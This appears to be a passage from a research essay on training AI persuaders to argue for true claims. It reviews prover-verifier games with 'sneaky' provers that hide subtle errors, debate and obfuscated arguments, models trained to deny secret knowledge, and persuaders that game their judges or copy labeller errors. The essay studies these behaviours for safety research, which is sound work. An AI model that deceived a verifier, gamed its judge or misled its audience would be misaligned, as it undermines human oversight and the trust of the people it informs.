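If the proxy judge never changes, the persuader has plenty of time to find its weaknesses. Designers can make this harder by training the judge on attempts to fool it, or by adding an opposing persuader that argues the other side. Both methods need a model that argues well for false claims, at least during training, which partly conflicts with the aim of building a persuader that is only good at arguing for true ones.

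### Provers and verifiers

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a judge against a persuader. A powerful *prover* sends a message about a yes-or-no question to a weaker *verifier*, which tries to answer correctly. The prover always argues for "yes", so it helps the verifier when the answer is yes and tries to deceive it when the answer is no. The verifier is *complete* if some prover can convince it whenever the answer is yes, and *sound* if no prover can trick it into a false yes.

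The outcome depends on which of the two chooses its strategy first. If the prover chooses first and the verifier then adapts, the prover does best by sending uninformative messages, because any information would also help the verifier spot the cases where the answer is no. If the verifier chooses first, before seeing the question, Anil and colleagues proved that the game settles only on strategies that are complete and sound. A judge should therefore be prepared for the best attack any persuader could find, not just for the habits of the current one.

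In one test, the verifier had to determine whether an image contained a plus sign of a particular colour. It could look at only part of the image, so the prover sent it messages indicating where to look. After the researchers froze the verifier and kept optimizing the messages against it, its "yes" answers were still right at least 99% of the time. A verifier trained with a prover that always cooperated scored 0% on the same measure. Similarly, a judge trained alongside a persuader that argues only for the truth may never learn to check the persuader's claims, and would then accept a dishonest persuader's claims too.

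### Helpful and sneaky solutions

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, adapted the game to language models. Their prover wrote solutions to school maths problems with known answers. It was randomly instructed either to solve the problem correctly (the helpful role) or to reach a wrong answer through a subtle flaw (the sneaky role). In both roles it tried to convince the verifier, a much smaller model that gave each solution a score, V.

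One sneaky solution is about two flatmates splitting the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The solution's only error is dividing 1,150 by 400 and getting 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75.

Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The researchers train a new verifier on solutions from the original prover and those of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones.
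2. They freeze the verifier and use reinforcement learning to train a new prover against it.
3. They add this prover's solutions to the verifier's training data and start again.

The main part of the verifier's loss, the quantity that its training reduces, compares a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem:

−ln σ(V(correct) − V(incorrect)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

If the correct solution scores 2 points higher than the incorrect one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

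The prover's reward depends on whether the solution's correctness fits the assigned role. In the simplest version, the prover earns V if it fits and −2 if it doesn't. For the helpful role, this is close to a truth-conditioned reward, except that a wrong solution costs the same however convincing it is. The version that worked best first subtracts the average score of a group of attempts, which gives V′:

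- If V′ is positive, the reward is V′ when correctness fits the role and −V′ when it doesn't.
- Otherwise, the reward is −1.

In the helpful role, the first rule has the same form as the signed shift, with the group's average in place of the judge's initial belief. The second rule penalizes an unconvincing solution equally whether it is right or wrong, so it prioritizes being convincing over being correct.

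Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the simpler reward worked less well because the two roles developed different writing styles. A very small model could tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones throughout training, so the verifier could recognise the style without checking the maths. With the other reward, the roles became hard to tell apart by the last round. The researchers didn't tune the simpler reward thoroughly, so it might do better with more tuning. But any judge could learn to rely on style instead of checking claims if it is trained alongside a persuader that writes differently when it knows a claim is false.

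The sneaky prover needed more steps in each successive round to fool a verifier whose initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes.

Seventy-five people then made nearly 16,000 judgements about whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each. Solutions from a model trained only to get the right answer became harder and slower for people to check as training went on, while the helpful prover's solutions became easier and quicker to check from round to round. By the end, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the original model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. No people took part in the training, so this is good evidence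 that training with a model as judge can produce habits that help people, at least for short calculations.

In a pilot, ten people also seemed to get worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue may have contributed.

### What the game costs

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that the helpful prover solved about 60% of problems, compared with about 80% for a model trained only for correct answers. A persuader with the same tradeoff would be easier to check but wrong more often.

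Kim and Lee avoided this problem by using separate models to solve problems and explain the solutions. They trained the first model, the solver, only to get right answers, and then froze it. The second model, the translator, rewrote the solver's work for the verifier to check. In its faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it was given the correct answer and had to argue for a different one. The solver got 57.0% of 1,024 test problems right and the faithful translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a prover trained in the ordinary game. The ordinary prover may have scored lower partly because it couldn't work through the problem before writing its explanation. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

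Designers could divide a persuader in the same way, with one model estimating how likely a claim is to be true and another arguing for that estimate. They would then have to decide what the second model should do when the first is wrong. When the solver is wrong, Kim and Lee's reward penalises the translator for making the answer more convincing than average, but it gives every less convincing version a flat penalty of 2. Kim and Lee normalised the scores within groups of four attempts, so the penalty for a convincing version can't exceed about 1.7. The translator is therefore penalised less for a slightly convincing version than for an unconvincing one. A truth-conditioned reward would have to drop the flat penalty when the solver is wrong.

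Another drawback is that Kirchner and colleagues used the same model as both the helpful and the sneaky prover, with different instructions for each role. Training made it better at both, and anyone who could write its instructions could ask for the sneaky one. Sharing the weights may also have harmed the helpful role, whose accuracy fell toward the end of each round. Developers could instead train the sneaky prover as a separate model and never release it, as Davidson proposed for his manipulative persuader. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers to test their verifiers, but they didn't test whether a model trained only in the helpful role would still argue well for wrong answers if told to.

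### Letting the judge hear both sides

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge chooses between them. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. A program marked which quotations really appeared in the story. For comparison, a lone persuader argued for one of the two answers, which was correct half the time. These are the shares of questions that the judges got right:

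| Help for the judge | Model as judge | People as judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Lone persuader | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues made the persuaders stronger without training them, mainly by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and having another model pick the most persuasive. A model acting as judge became more accurate when stronger persuaders debated each other, but less accurate when a stronger persuader argued alone, because the selection then helped the wrong side more than the right one.

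The marked quotations were essential because without them, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an opponent would prevent the fabrication that Wei and colleagues saw when they rewarded belief change.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, did train the persuaders, using the same collection of stories and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The reward was the confidence of a judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo they had fine-tuned on human verdicts. Training the model to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. After they trained a lone persuader, the judge agreed with it in about half of cases, up from 36%, but the judge's verdicts became no more accurate.

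The models learned different habits from the two kinds of training. Trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had before training. Trained lone persuaders seemed to quote less, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech was repeated from the first. When Arnesen and colleagues replaced the original judge with GPT-4o, the debaters' success rates correlated closely with their earlier ones (0.98), but the lone persuaders' correlated much less (0.51). The lone persuaders had apparently learned some tricks that worked only on the original judge.

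Arnesen and colleagues also tested how much of debate's advantage comes from the opponent's replies. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge was right 68% of the time with a lone persuader and 77% of the time with a debate. When it read speeches by two lone persuaders who had not seen each other's, it was right 75% of the time. Most of the benefit therefore came from seeing a case for each answer. Single-round debates, in which nobody could reply, were as useful as two-round debates. An opponent might still expose bad arguments in other settings, but this experiment gives little support for relying on one to do so.

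### What a truth label would change

The lone persuader setup resembles truth-conditioned training more closely than debate does, because in both, one model tries to change one judge's belief and is rewarded for succeeding. But the lone persuader was rewarded just as much for convincing the judge of a wrong answer.

A persuader that has read the story can usually identify the right answer, so with a label it would learn to use a trick, such as repeating quotations, only when arguing for right answers. The judge's verdicts would become more accurate, but the arguments would be no better, and the persuader would still have learned a trick that works for false claims.

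An opponent helps with this because both sides can use the same trick, so its effects roughly cancel out. But the designers can't make the opponent's reward depend on the truth too. If the opponent lost reward for persuading the judge of a falsehood, it would learn to argue badly whenever it had the wrong side, leaving the persuader with no real opposition. They have to reward the opponent for winning whether or not its side is true, which makes it another model that developers shouldn't release.

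Rewarding debaters for winning also encourages exaggeration. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano consider a claim with a 98% chance of being true. If one debater says 98% and the other says 99.99%, the second will look better 98% of the time, although the first is right about the odds. They therefore scored debaters with a proper scoring rule, which penalizes the rare failures enough to remove the advantage of exaggerating.

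### People who already have an opinion

The judges in the story experiments had no reason to prefer either answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with strong views about COVID-19, half of them mainstream and half sceptical. Each person judged whether factual claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viruses than surgical masks. After judging a claim, they spent three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o adviser, then judged it again. The adviser argued for the right answer about half the time.

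Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while the lone adviser left it almost unchanged, going from 61.4% to 60.0%. People with mainstream views ended about 15 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after talking to the lone adviser. They went from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of conversations with the adviser and 8.6% of debates. Sceptical people were 4.7 points more accurate after a debate than after talking to the adviser, but that gap wasn't statistically significant.

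The lone adviser looks worse in this comparison than a truthful one would. Rahman and colleagues' detailed results imply that accuracy rose from about 62% to 84% when the adviser was right and fell from about 61% to 37% when it was wrong. The shift toward truth (T) was therefore about 22 points and the shift toward falsehood (F) about 23.5, a ratio of 0.9. GPT-4o's results were similar in the conspiracy experiments when it was free to lie.

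An adviser that was always right would have left people at 84%, well above the 70% they reached with debate. If the adviser is right in a fraction r of conversations, people's final accuracy is about 37 + 47r percent, which matches debate when r is about 0.7. A persuader that reliably picked the right side more often than that would help people more than debate, assuming they responded to it in the same way. Truth-conditioned training with a hidden label is meant to produce such a persuader.

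In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four hard questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question GPT-3.5, a model much weaker than current ones, and knew that it was usually but not always right. Half of the participants first read arguments for both answers. Participants got 71% of the questions right, fewer than the 75% they would have got by accepting the model's first answers.

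People who had read both sides got 73% right, compared with 69% for the others, but the analysis found no clear benefit overall. The arguments helped on questions the model had got wrong, but they also made people less inclined to follow the model in general, which is a disadvantage when it is right three times out of four. In a second study, people used the internet to check a model's answers, and some received research guidance from the same model. People with and without this guidance became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

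Recchia and colleagues tested only simple methods, not full debates, but their results fit the calculation from the COVID-19 study. Hearing the other side helps most when the first persuader is often wrong, so an opponent would become less valuable to users as truth-conditioned training made the persuader more reliable. The opponent could remain useful during training, while the persuader is still unreliable.

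Rahman and colleagues also had language models play judges with the participants' backgrounds and beliefs. With debate, these simulated judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people. The higher accuracy helps when supervising an AI system, but it is a reason for caution when using the models as stand-ins for people, because they evidently didn't respond to the arguments as the people did.

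### Training the listener to give way at the right time

Training a judge only on attempts to fool it can make it reject valid corrections too. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), who also developed LACIE, address this in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. Their method, Persuasion-Balanced Training, trains listeners to accept corrections as well as resist misinformation.

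Two small models discussed trivia questions with known answers. At each turn they produced several alternative replies, so the conversation branched. Some replies tried to persuade through logic, emotion or credibility, and others came from a listener instructed to be accepting or resistant. Each reply earned a point if its answer was correct, plus all the points earned by the replies that followed from it. For example, a reply that gave no correct answer but led to two that did would score 2.

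The researchers then paired alternative replies to the same message and trained models to prefer the one with the higher score. They used equal numbers of pairs in which the better reply accepted a correction and pairs in which it resisted a false claim. These are the results for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, as percentages of test cases:

| Training | Kept a right answer when challenged | Accepted a correction | Overall |
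|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| Accepting only | 41.7 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| Resisting only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
| Both | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

A judge trained only to resist persuasion would be nearly useless for truth-conditioned training, because the persuader would get almost no reward for correcting the judge's mistakes. The balanced model did much better, and it also stopped changing its answers for no reason. When someone merely expressed doubt and asked if it was sure, the untrained model's accuracy fell from 73% to 40%, while the balanced model's stayed at 73%.

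However, the balanced listeners probably didn't learn much about judging arguments. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with about 96% accuracy whether a smaller Llama model would change its answer, using only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the proposed one. How confident each message sounded made no significant difference. The model's decisions depended mostly on how both answers compared with its existing knowledge.

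That works well for a model in a trivia discussion, but a proxy judge has to respond to the arguments themselves. So even balanced training still needs claims whose truth the judge doesn't already know, such as forecasts that resolved after its training data ended.

### Flaws that nobody can find

The main theoretical limit on using an opponent is that it may recognize that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano, who call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, found it in experiments where people debated physics questions.

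Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its prime factors is extremely hard. A dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without finding a factor. The dishonest debater can likewise insist that the honest proof contains a mistake, without saying where.

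Barnes and Christiano could build less obvious arguments for every physics question they studied, so a judge might learn to distrust this one and still be fooled by others. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, then argues that this claim implies the answer. Repeating this many times produces a long argument in which even the debater doesn't know where the false steps are. If a 200-step argument has one false step, a judge who checks 10 steps at random has only a 5% chance of finding it. The judge can't reject all long arguments either, because many honest ones are just as long and would also fail if a single step were wrong.

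Truth labels solve part of this problem. During training, a persuader loses reward if it convinces the judge of a false claim with an obfuscated argument, even if nobody can find the flaw. But it could still earn full reward for using such an argument to support a true claim, and the opponent couldn't expose it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the opponent's job. The prover breaks its argument into smaller claims, and its opponent, the estimator, only has to say how probable each one is. The prover then picks an estimate to challenge and says whether it is too high or too low. For RSA-2048, the estimator could give each of the dishonest debater's two claims a probability of 50%. The prover doesn't know where the factors are either, so it can't reliably show that either estimate is too low.

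*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) notes that the guarantee for this method relies on assumptions about stability. It holds only on average over many questions, so the debaters could still be dishonest on a small share of them. The estimator's winning reply may also depend in a complicated way on what the dishonest prover does.

The strongest reply so far is *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which describes a protocol where honesty is the best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other debater does. If the original claim is wrong, an opponent who follows the rules honestly will almost certainly win. The proof is about the protocol's rules, so it doesn't guarantee that training would lead real models to the honest strategy. The paper also proves that any protocol whose only information about human judgement comes from verdicts needs at least about as many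 of them as this one to have a reasonable chance of finding a flawed step.

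## Whether the behaviour carries over to claims without labels

Labels, judges and opponents can help train a persuader only on claims that somebody has already settled, but people would mostly want its help with unsettled claims. Its behaviour on those claims depends on the rule it learned in training, and several quite different rules would earn nearly the same reward.

### Four rules that fit the same labels

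A persuader trained on labelled claims could learn any of these:

- the *own-belief rule*: argue for whatever it believes is true
- the *labeller rule*: argue for whatever the labellers would say
- the *familiar-topic rule*: argue carefully on topics that resemble the training set, and behave as it did before training on everything else
- the *prompt rule*: argue well for whichever side the prompt implies

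If the labels are correct and the persuader knows its subjects, its beliefs match the labels, so the own-belief rule and the labeller rule get the same reward. The familiar-topic rule gets just as much, since every training claim is on a familiar topic. The prompt rule gets full reward if the prompt contains the label. If the label is hidden, the prompt rule can still get a high reward when a claim's wording reveals whether it is true, for instance because someone wrote the false claims by altering true ones.

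Such clues are hard to remove. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues built sets of maths and programming answers marked right or wrong, and tried to remove anything that would reveal the marks. AI agents working on these sets still found shortcuts. The most common answer to a maths problem was often the right one, and grouping programs by the model that had written them helped predict which ones worked.

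An unlabelled claim shows how the rules differ. Suppose a town is about to open a bypass, and the claim is that traffic in the centre will still be below its present level in ten years. The persuader has read about similar towns where new roads soon filled up, so it gives the claim a probability of 0.3. Labellers would rely on the council's published forecast and put it at 0.8. A resident asks the persuader to explain to a neighbour why the bypass will fix the traffic, and the neighbour starts at 0.5. If training used a proper scoring rule, these are the likely results:

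| Rule | What the persuader does | Credence it aims for |
|---|---|---|
| Own-belief | Explains what happened in similar towns | 0.3 |
| Labeller | Presents the council's forecast as reliable | 0.8 |
| Familiar-topic | Falls back on its old habits, perhaps including made-up traffic figures | Hard to predict |
| Prompt | Makes the strongest case for the bypass | Close to 1 |

Nobody can score this conversation for ten years, but changing its details would help show which rule the persuader follows. If the resident asked why the bypass will fail, the prompt rule's target for the neighbour's belief would be 0 instead of 1, while the own-belief and labeller rules would keep their targets. If the persuader read a traffic survey that labellers never see, only its own belief would change, so only the own-belief rule would have a new target. If the claim concerned a bypass that opened thirty years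 ago and the training set was full of history questions, a persuader following the familiar-topic rule would argue carefully.

Designers want the own-belief rule, but it guarantees only honesty. If the persuader is wrong about the other towns, it will mislead the neighbour while believing what it says.

### Getting a model to report what it knows

Telling the own-belief rule from the labeller rule is a version of eliciting latent knowledge, the older problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can check only some of its answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explained the problem with an imaginary vault, where an AI system protects a diamond by predicting what a camera will show after each action it could take. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a false picture. To predict that picture correctly,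 the system must represent the tampering somewhere, although nobody watching the video could see it. The developers therefore add a reporter, a component that answers questions about what is really happening, and train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answers.

Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in that training. A *direct translator* puts the system's information into words. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when the video fools people, and the developers built the reporter for those cases. The own-belief rule corresponds to the direct translator, and the labeller rule corresponds to the human simulator.

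Christiano and colleagues found it plausible that direct translation would be the most natural thing for a model to learn, but they wanted a method that would work even in the worst case. They pointed out that any mistake by the labellers favours the simulator, because the simulator reproduces the mistake. A persuader has the same incentive whenever it can predict which labels are wrong, for example when errors cluster on one topic. The difference in reward may be small, but it favours reproducing the errors throughout training.

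Truth labels have an advantage over the answers in the vault example because they don't all come from human judgement. If a persuader correctly gives a future event a 70% chance and well-informed people give it 50%, copying them worsens its Brier score by an average of 0.04 per question. Resolved forecasts therefore penalise a persuader for copying current opinion when its own estimate is better, but not for predicting what the official record will say instead of what is true. A persuader trained on questions about reported measles cases could learn to argue for the number that will be reported, and mislead people about how many cases there really were.

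Research on latent knowledge has made progress since 2021, mostly in settings where the researchers already know the answer. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective way to extract the secret was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let it continue. *MechELK* (2026) tests its method on questions about common misconceptions and on models deliberately trained to answer wrongly. In both cases, the researchers can check against an answer key whether the extraction worked. Because such tests cover only knowledge that people also have, they can't show directly that a method works on questions where the model knows more than anyone checking it.

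A simpler approach is to ask the model for a probability. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred each model's belief about a case from a large number of responses, then compared it with a single stated probability. For the best models, the stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the inferred belief, but it was much less informative for weak models. Designers could therefore ask a capable persuader for its probability before each conversation and check whether its arguments move the audience toward that number. This would catch a persuader that gives the bypass claim 0.3 when asked but argues its listener up to 0.8. It wouldn't catch one that simulates labellers in every answer, because its stated probability would match its arguments.

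Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to prevent the problem during training. They told the model how reliable its evaluator was in each training example, then described an ideal evaluator when they used the model. In one experiment, the model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. The reward for agreeing with wrong answers varied, and each prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When the trained models were given a description they had never seen in training, of an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all, they accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for models trained without the descriptions. Shuffling the descriptions removed the benefit, so the extra text alone didn't produce it.

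For a persuader, the equivalent would be to state where each label came from and how often that source is wrong, then specify a perfect source after training. The evidence is thin. In the arithmetic experiment, three of the nine training runs failed to overcome the model's habit of agreeing. In a second experiment, on political even-handedness, the method raised the score of a model trained on biased articles from 49.8% to 64.8%, but the same model without any of this training scored 82.0%. The method would also require designers to know, at least roughly, how their labellers go wrong.

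### Learning more than the labels contain

A second line of research asks what happens when the student knows more than the teacher. In *weak-to-strong generalization*, a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels becomes more accurate than the weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the term as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

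(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it is trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that copied all its teacher's errors would recover none of it.

When a model at the level of GPT-2 supplied the labels for GPT-4, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues also rewarded it for making confident predictions. The results were much worse when predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer. So a strong model can avoid some of its teacher's mistakes, apparently because it is already good at the task and the labels only indicate which task it is. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*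 (2026) supports this explanation with a mathematical model in which weak labels elicit features the strong model learned earlier, up to a limit on accuracy.

This is mildly encouraging for the own-belief rule, because it suggests that a persuader might learn to argue for the truth even from imperfect labels. But students also learn some of their teachers' errors. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) found that these copied errors limited the student's accuracy. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually erased the student's advantage. Using a flawed automated labeller to label more claims could therefore make the persuader worse.

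Burns and colleagues warned that copying a supervisor's mistakes may be a bigger danger when the supervisors are human. There was no particular reason for their strong models to be good at predicting a weak model's mistakes, but future models will probably be very good at predicting what people will say. For a persuader trained on thousands of published fact-checks, predicting the verdict may be easier than working out whether the claim is true.

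Recent methods recover much more of the gap. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to estimate from a weak model's internal activity whether each of its labels was correct. They then trained a strong model only on the labels with the highest estimates. On general-knowledge questions, filtered labels from a weak model with 52.6% accuracy raised a large model's accuracy from 79.4% to 87.1%, compared with 87.0% for correct labels. Across eight pairs of models, the filtered labels were statistically indistinguishable from correct ones in five, better in one and worse in two.

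The filter needed some correct labels for training. It worked on new questions in the same format but became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. A persuader might have the same limitation, and its claims can differ in format as well as subject. Someone who learns to judge one-sentence trivia claims gets little practice with a claim about road traffic that depends on several uncertain assumptions.

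Wen, Qiu and colleagues used nine copies of an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 to search for better weak-to-strong methods. On a set of chatbot preferences, two of the researchers spent a week tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on maths and programming, but another method that worked on maths failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the agents' top methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

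The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and get a score based on the correct labels. These scores helped them choose between methods, but wouldn't be available for claims without labels. A method found this way could still work on such claims, but the 97% figure doesn't show how often that would happen.

### Evidence from new questions

No experiment has tested whether a persuader trained on labelled claims also favours the truth on unlabelled ones. The closest positive result comes from LACIE, the method that trained models to sound confident only when they were right. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues took Mistral-7B models trained on trivia and tested them on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. Other models judged how often the answers were truthful and how often they were informative:

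| Training | Truthful | Informative |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 99% |
| Correctness alone | 39% | 97% |
| LACIE | 55% | 90% |

LACIE raised truthfulness by 28 points, but some of that gain came from more answers like "I don't know", which avoid falsehoods but give no information. In the table, 55% of the LACIE model's answers were truthful and 10% were uninformative, so at least 45% were both truthful and informative, compared with at most 27% before training and at most 39% after training on correctness alone. Part of the improvement must therefore be real, assuming the judge models were accurate.

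The result is evidence against a very narrow familiar-topic rule that would limit the improvement to trivia. Both tests, though, consist of short factual questions with answer keys. TruthfulQA can detect whether a model repeats popular errors. But careful labellers wrote its answer key, so the test can't distinguish a model that follows the truth from one that predicts what a careful labeller would write.

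A broader study found much less transfer. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, from a 2026 project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, uses an imaginary chatbot from 1543 to distinguish honesty from truth-seeking. The chatbot learned mostly from church texts and sincerely tells a user that the Earth doesn't go round the Sun. It is honest, but it hasn't questioned its belief by considering the astronomical evidence. The study lists seven ways of failing to seek the truth, such as hiding confusion behind technical detail, avoiding offensive conclusions, and favouring whatever one already believes. It found promising measures for six of them.

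The researchers trained models to improve on one measure and tested them on others. Outside the training conditions, performance stayed the same or got worse about half the time. None of the training in this comparison made models more accurate on forecasting questions. The researchers also tried various system prompts (standing instructions to a model) and found no correlation between how much a prompt helped with forecasting and how much it helped with predicting the outcome of academic reviews. This last result concerns prompts, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

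One of the researchers' experiments rewarded forecasts by their Brier score, which is close to a truth-conditioned reward without an audience. This made forecasts on similar questions more accurate and better calibrated, and made the models less inclined to avoid offensive conclusions, but the researchers reported no general improvement. This is roughly what we would expect from the familiar-topic rule.

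Another reward transferred far better. The model earned credit for each consideration it mentioned that also appeared in a human-written answer, and was not penalised for raising others or reaching a different conclusion. After this training it did much better on different subjects and different measures. It seemed to the researchers to have become better at thinking of considerations, but not obviously better at judging them. Training first on considerations and then on forecasts worked poorly. The researchers describe the study as preliminary, and it did not involve persuasion, but it suggests that a habit such as mentioning the main objections may carry over to new subjects more easily than good judgement about which side is right.

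Skill at persuasion may also carry over easily. Reedi's 2025 bachelor's thesis at the University of Groningen, *Optimizing LLMs for Persuasion Improves Generalization*, compared two ways of improving the instructions given to debating models, using the same kind of story questions as Khan and colleagues. One version kept instructions that helped a debater win, while the other kept those that led a pair of debaters to help the judge find the right answer. A language model then wrote variations on the instructions that were kept, for 20 generations.

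Reedi measured how far performance dropped on new questions. The drop was significantly smaller for instructions selected for persuasion than for those selected for truth in 8 of 12 conditions. Judges were also often at least as accurate on the new questions with the instructions selected for persuasion. Selecting for truth did better in some conditions, including one with 100 questions.

Instructions that work equally badly on old and new questions show no drop, so a small drop doesn't mean the instructions work well. Selection for persuasion also didn't use the answer key, so it had less opportunity to fit the key's peculiarities. The experiment never changed a model's weights, and some conditions used as few as three questions. It also used debates, so it provides little evidence about a lone persuader. In one run, instructions based on deception overtook those based on rational argument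 in the last two generations, so the skill that transferred wasn't necessarily honest.

The courtroom experiments, in which fabrication spread to house sales and nutrition advice, also suggest that persuasive habits, good and bad, generalise readily. The evidence that a preference for the truth generalises is much weaker.

### Preferring the truth and being able to argue against it

A persuader's disposition is which side it argues for when it can choose, and its ability is how well it argues for a side it is told to take. Training could change one without changing the other. For example, two persuaders could both choose the true side in 95 of 100 conversations, but when told to defend a falsehood, one could move its audience by 2 points out of 100 and the other by 15. A propagandist would notice this difference, but someone who only asks honest questions would not.

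Rewarding a model only for moving people toward the truth mainly changes what it tends to argue for, because a model that chooses its own side rarely has to argue for a claim it rates as false. But the skills it practises, such as anticipating objections, help it argue for either side. The model will most likely tend to argue for the truth but also become better at arguing for falsehoods, unless training teaches it to refuse.

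A persuader that refuses to defend falsehoods may still be able to defend them. Cywiński and colleagues trained models to deny a fact, but the models revealed it when someone else began the reply. A persuader might likewise defend a falsehood fluently if given the first sentence of the argument. The debates run by Carro and colleagues also showed that models can argue clearly against their own views.

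A model's disposition can also depend on its audience, as when the models in those debates switched to the judge's side. Carro and colleagues also asked the models to choose a side without any description of the judge. Comparing the two choices shows whether a model picks the side it believes or the side the judge will most easily accept. For a persuader trained with truth labels, the same comparison on factual claims would show whether the training had overcome the tendency to favour what the audience already believes.

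### A test that could separate the rules

A useful test would need claims that the persuader couldn't have learned to handle from its labels, but whose answers the researchers eventually find out. It could combine four elements:

1. *Hidden domains.* Designers remove every labelled claim about some subjects, such as medicine and economics, before training. Holding back a random tenth of all claims wouldn't be enough, because similar claims would remain in training and the familiar-topic rule would pass.
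2. *Questions that resolve after training.* The persuader discusses events that haven't happened yet, so neither it nor the labellers can have seen the answer.
3. *Claims that labellers got wrong.* Researchers collect claims on which the usual labelling process gave one answer and later evidence supports the other.
4. *Free and assigned sides.* In some conversations the persuader chooses what to argue. In others, the prompt tells it to defend the false side.

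The test should use people who start near the middle of the scale and compare the trained model with the same model before training, instructed to be accurate. A second useful comparison, with a model trained only to change beliefs, would separate the effect of the labels from the effect of practice at persuasion.

Claims that labellers got wrong are the hardest to find. If 4% of labels are wrong, researchers would have to recheck about 5,000 to find 200 errors. With 200 such claims, the share on which the persuader sides with the later evidence would have a margin of error of at most about 7 percentage points. That is precise enough to tell the two rules apart, because the share should be near zero under the labeller rule and, if the persuader knows better than the labellers, high under the own-belief rule.

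The persuader often won't know better than the labellers, and then arguing for what it believes gives the same result as arguing for what they would say. Researchers can distinguish the two rules by giving the persuader a document that labellers don't normally see, such as the raw results of a medical trial, in a random half of its conversations about each claim. If the document changes the persuader's private estimate but not the side it argues for, the persuader is probably following the labellers.

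These results would support each rule:

| Rule | Supporting result |
|---|---|
| Own-belief | The persuader moves people toward the later evidence in hidden domains, even where labellers were wrong, and changes sides when the document gives it good reason to |
| Labeller | It does well in hidden domains overall, but argues for the labellers' answer where they were wrong and ignores the document |
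| Familiar-topic | It favours the truth on new claims about the training subjects, but no more than the untrained model does in hidden domains |
| Prompt | Rewording the request changes its side, and it is about as persuasive for an assigned falsehood as for a truth |

A real persuader would probably mix these strategies. It might use its own judgement in physics, defer to fact-checkers on politics, and give way to a user who insists. The researchers should therefore report results by subject, since an average could hide one on which the persuader reliably misleads people.

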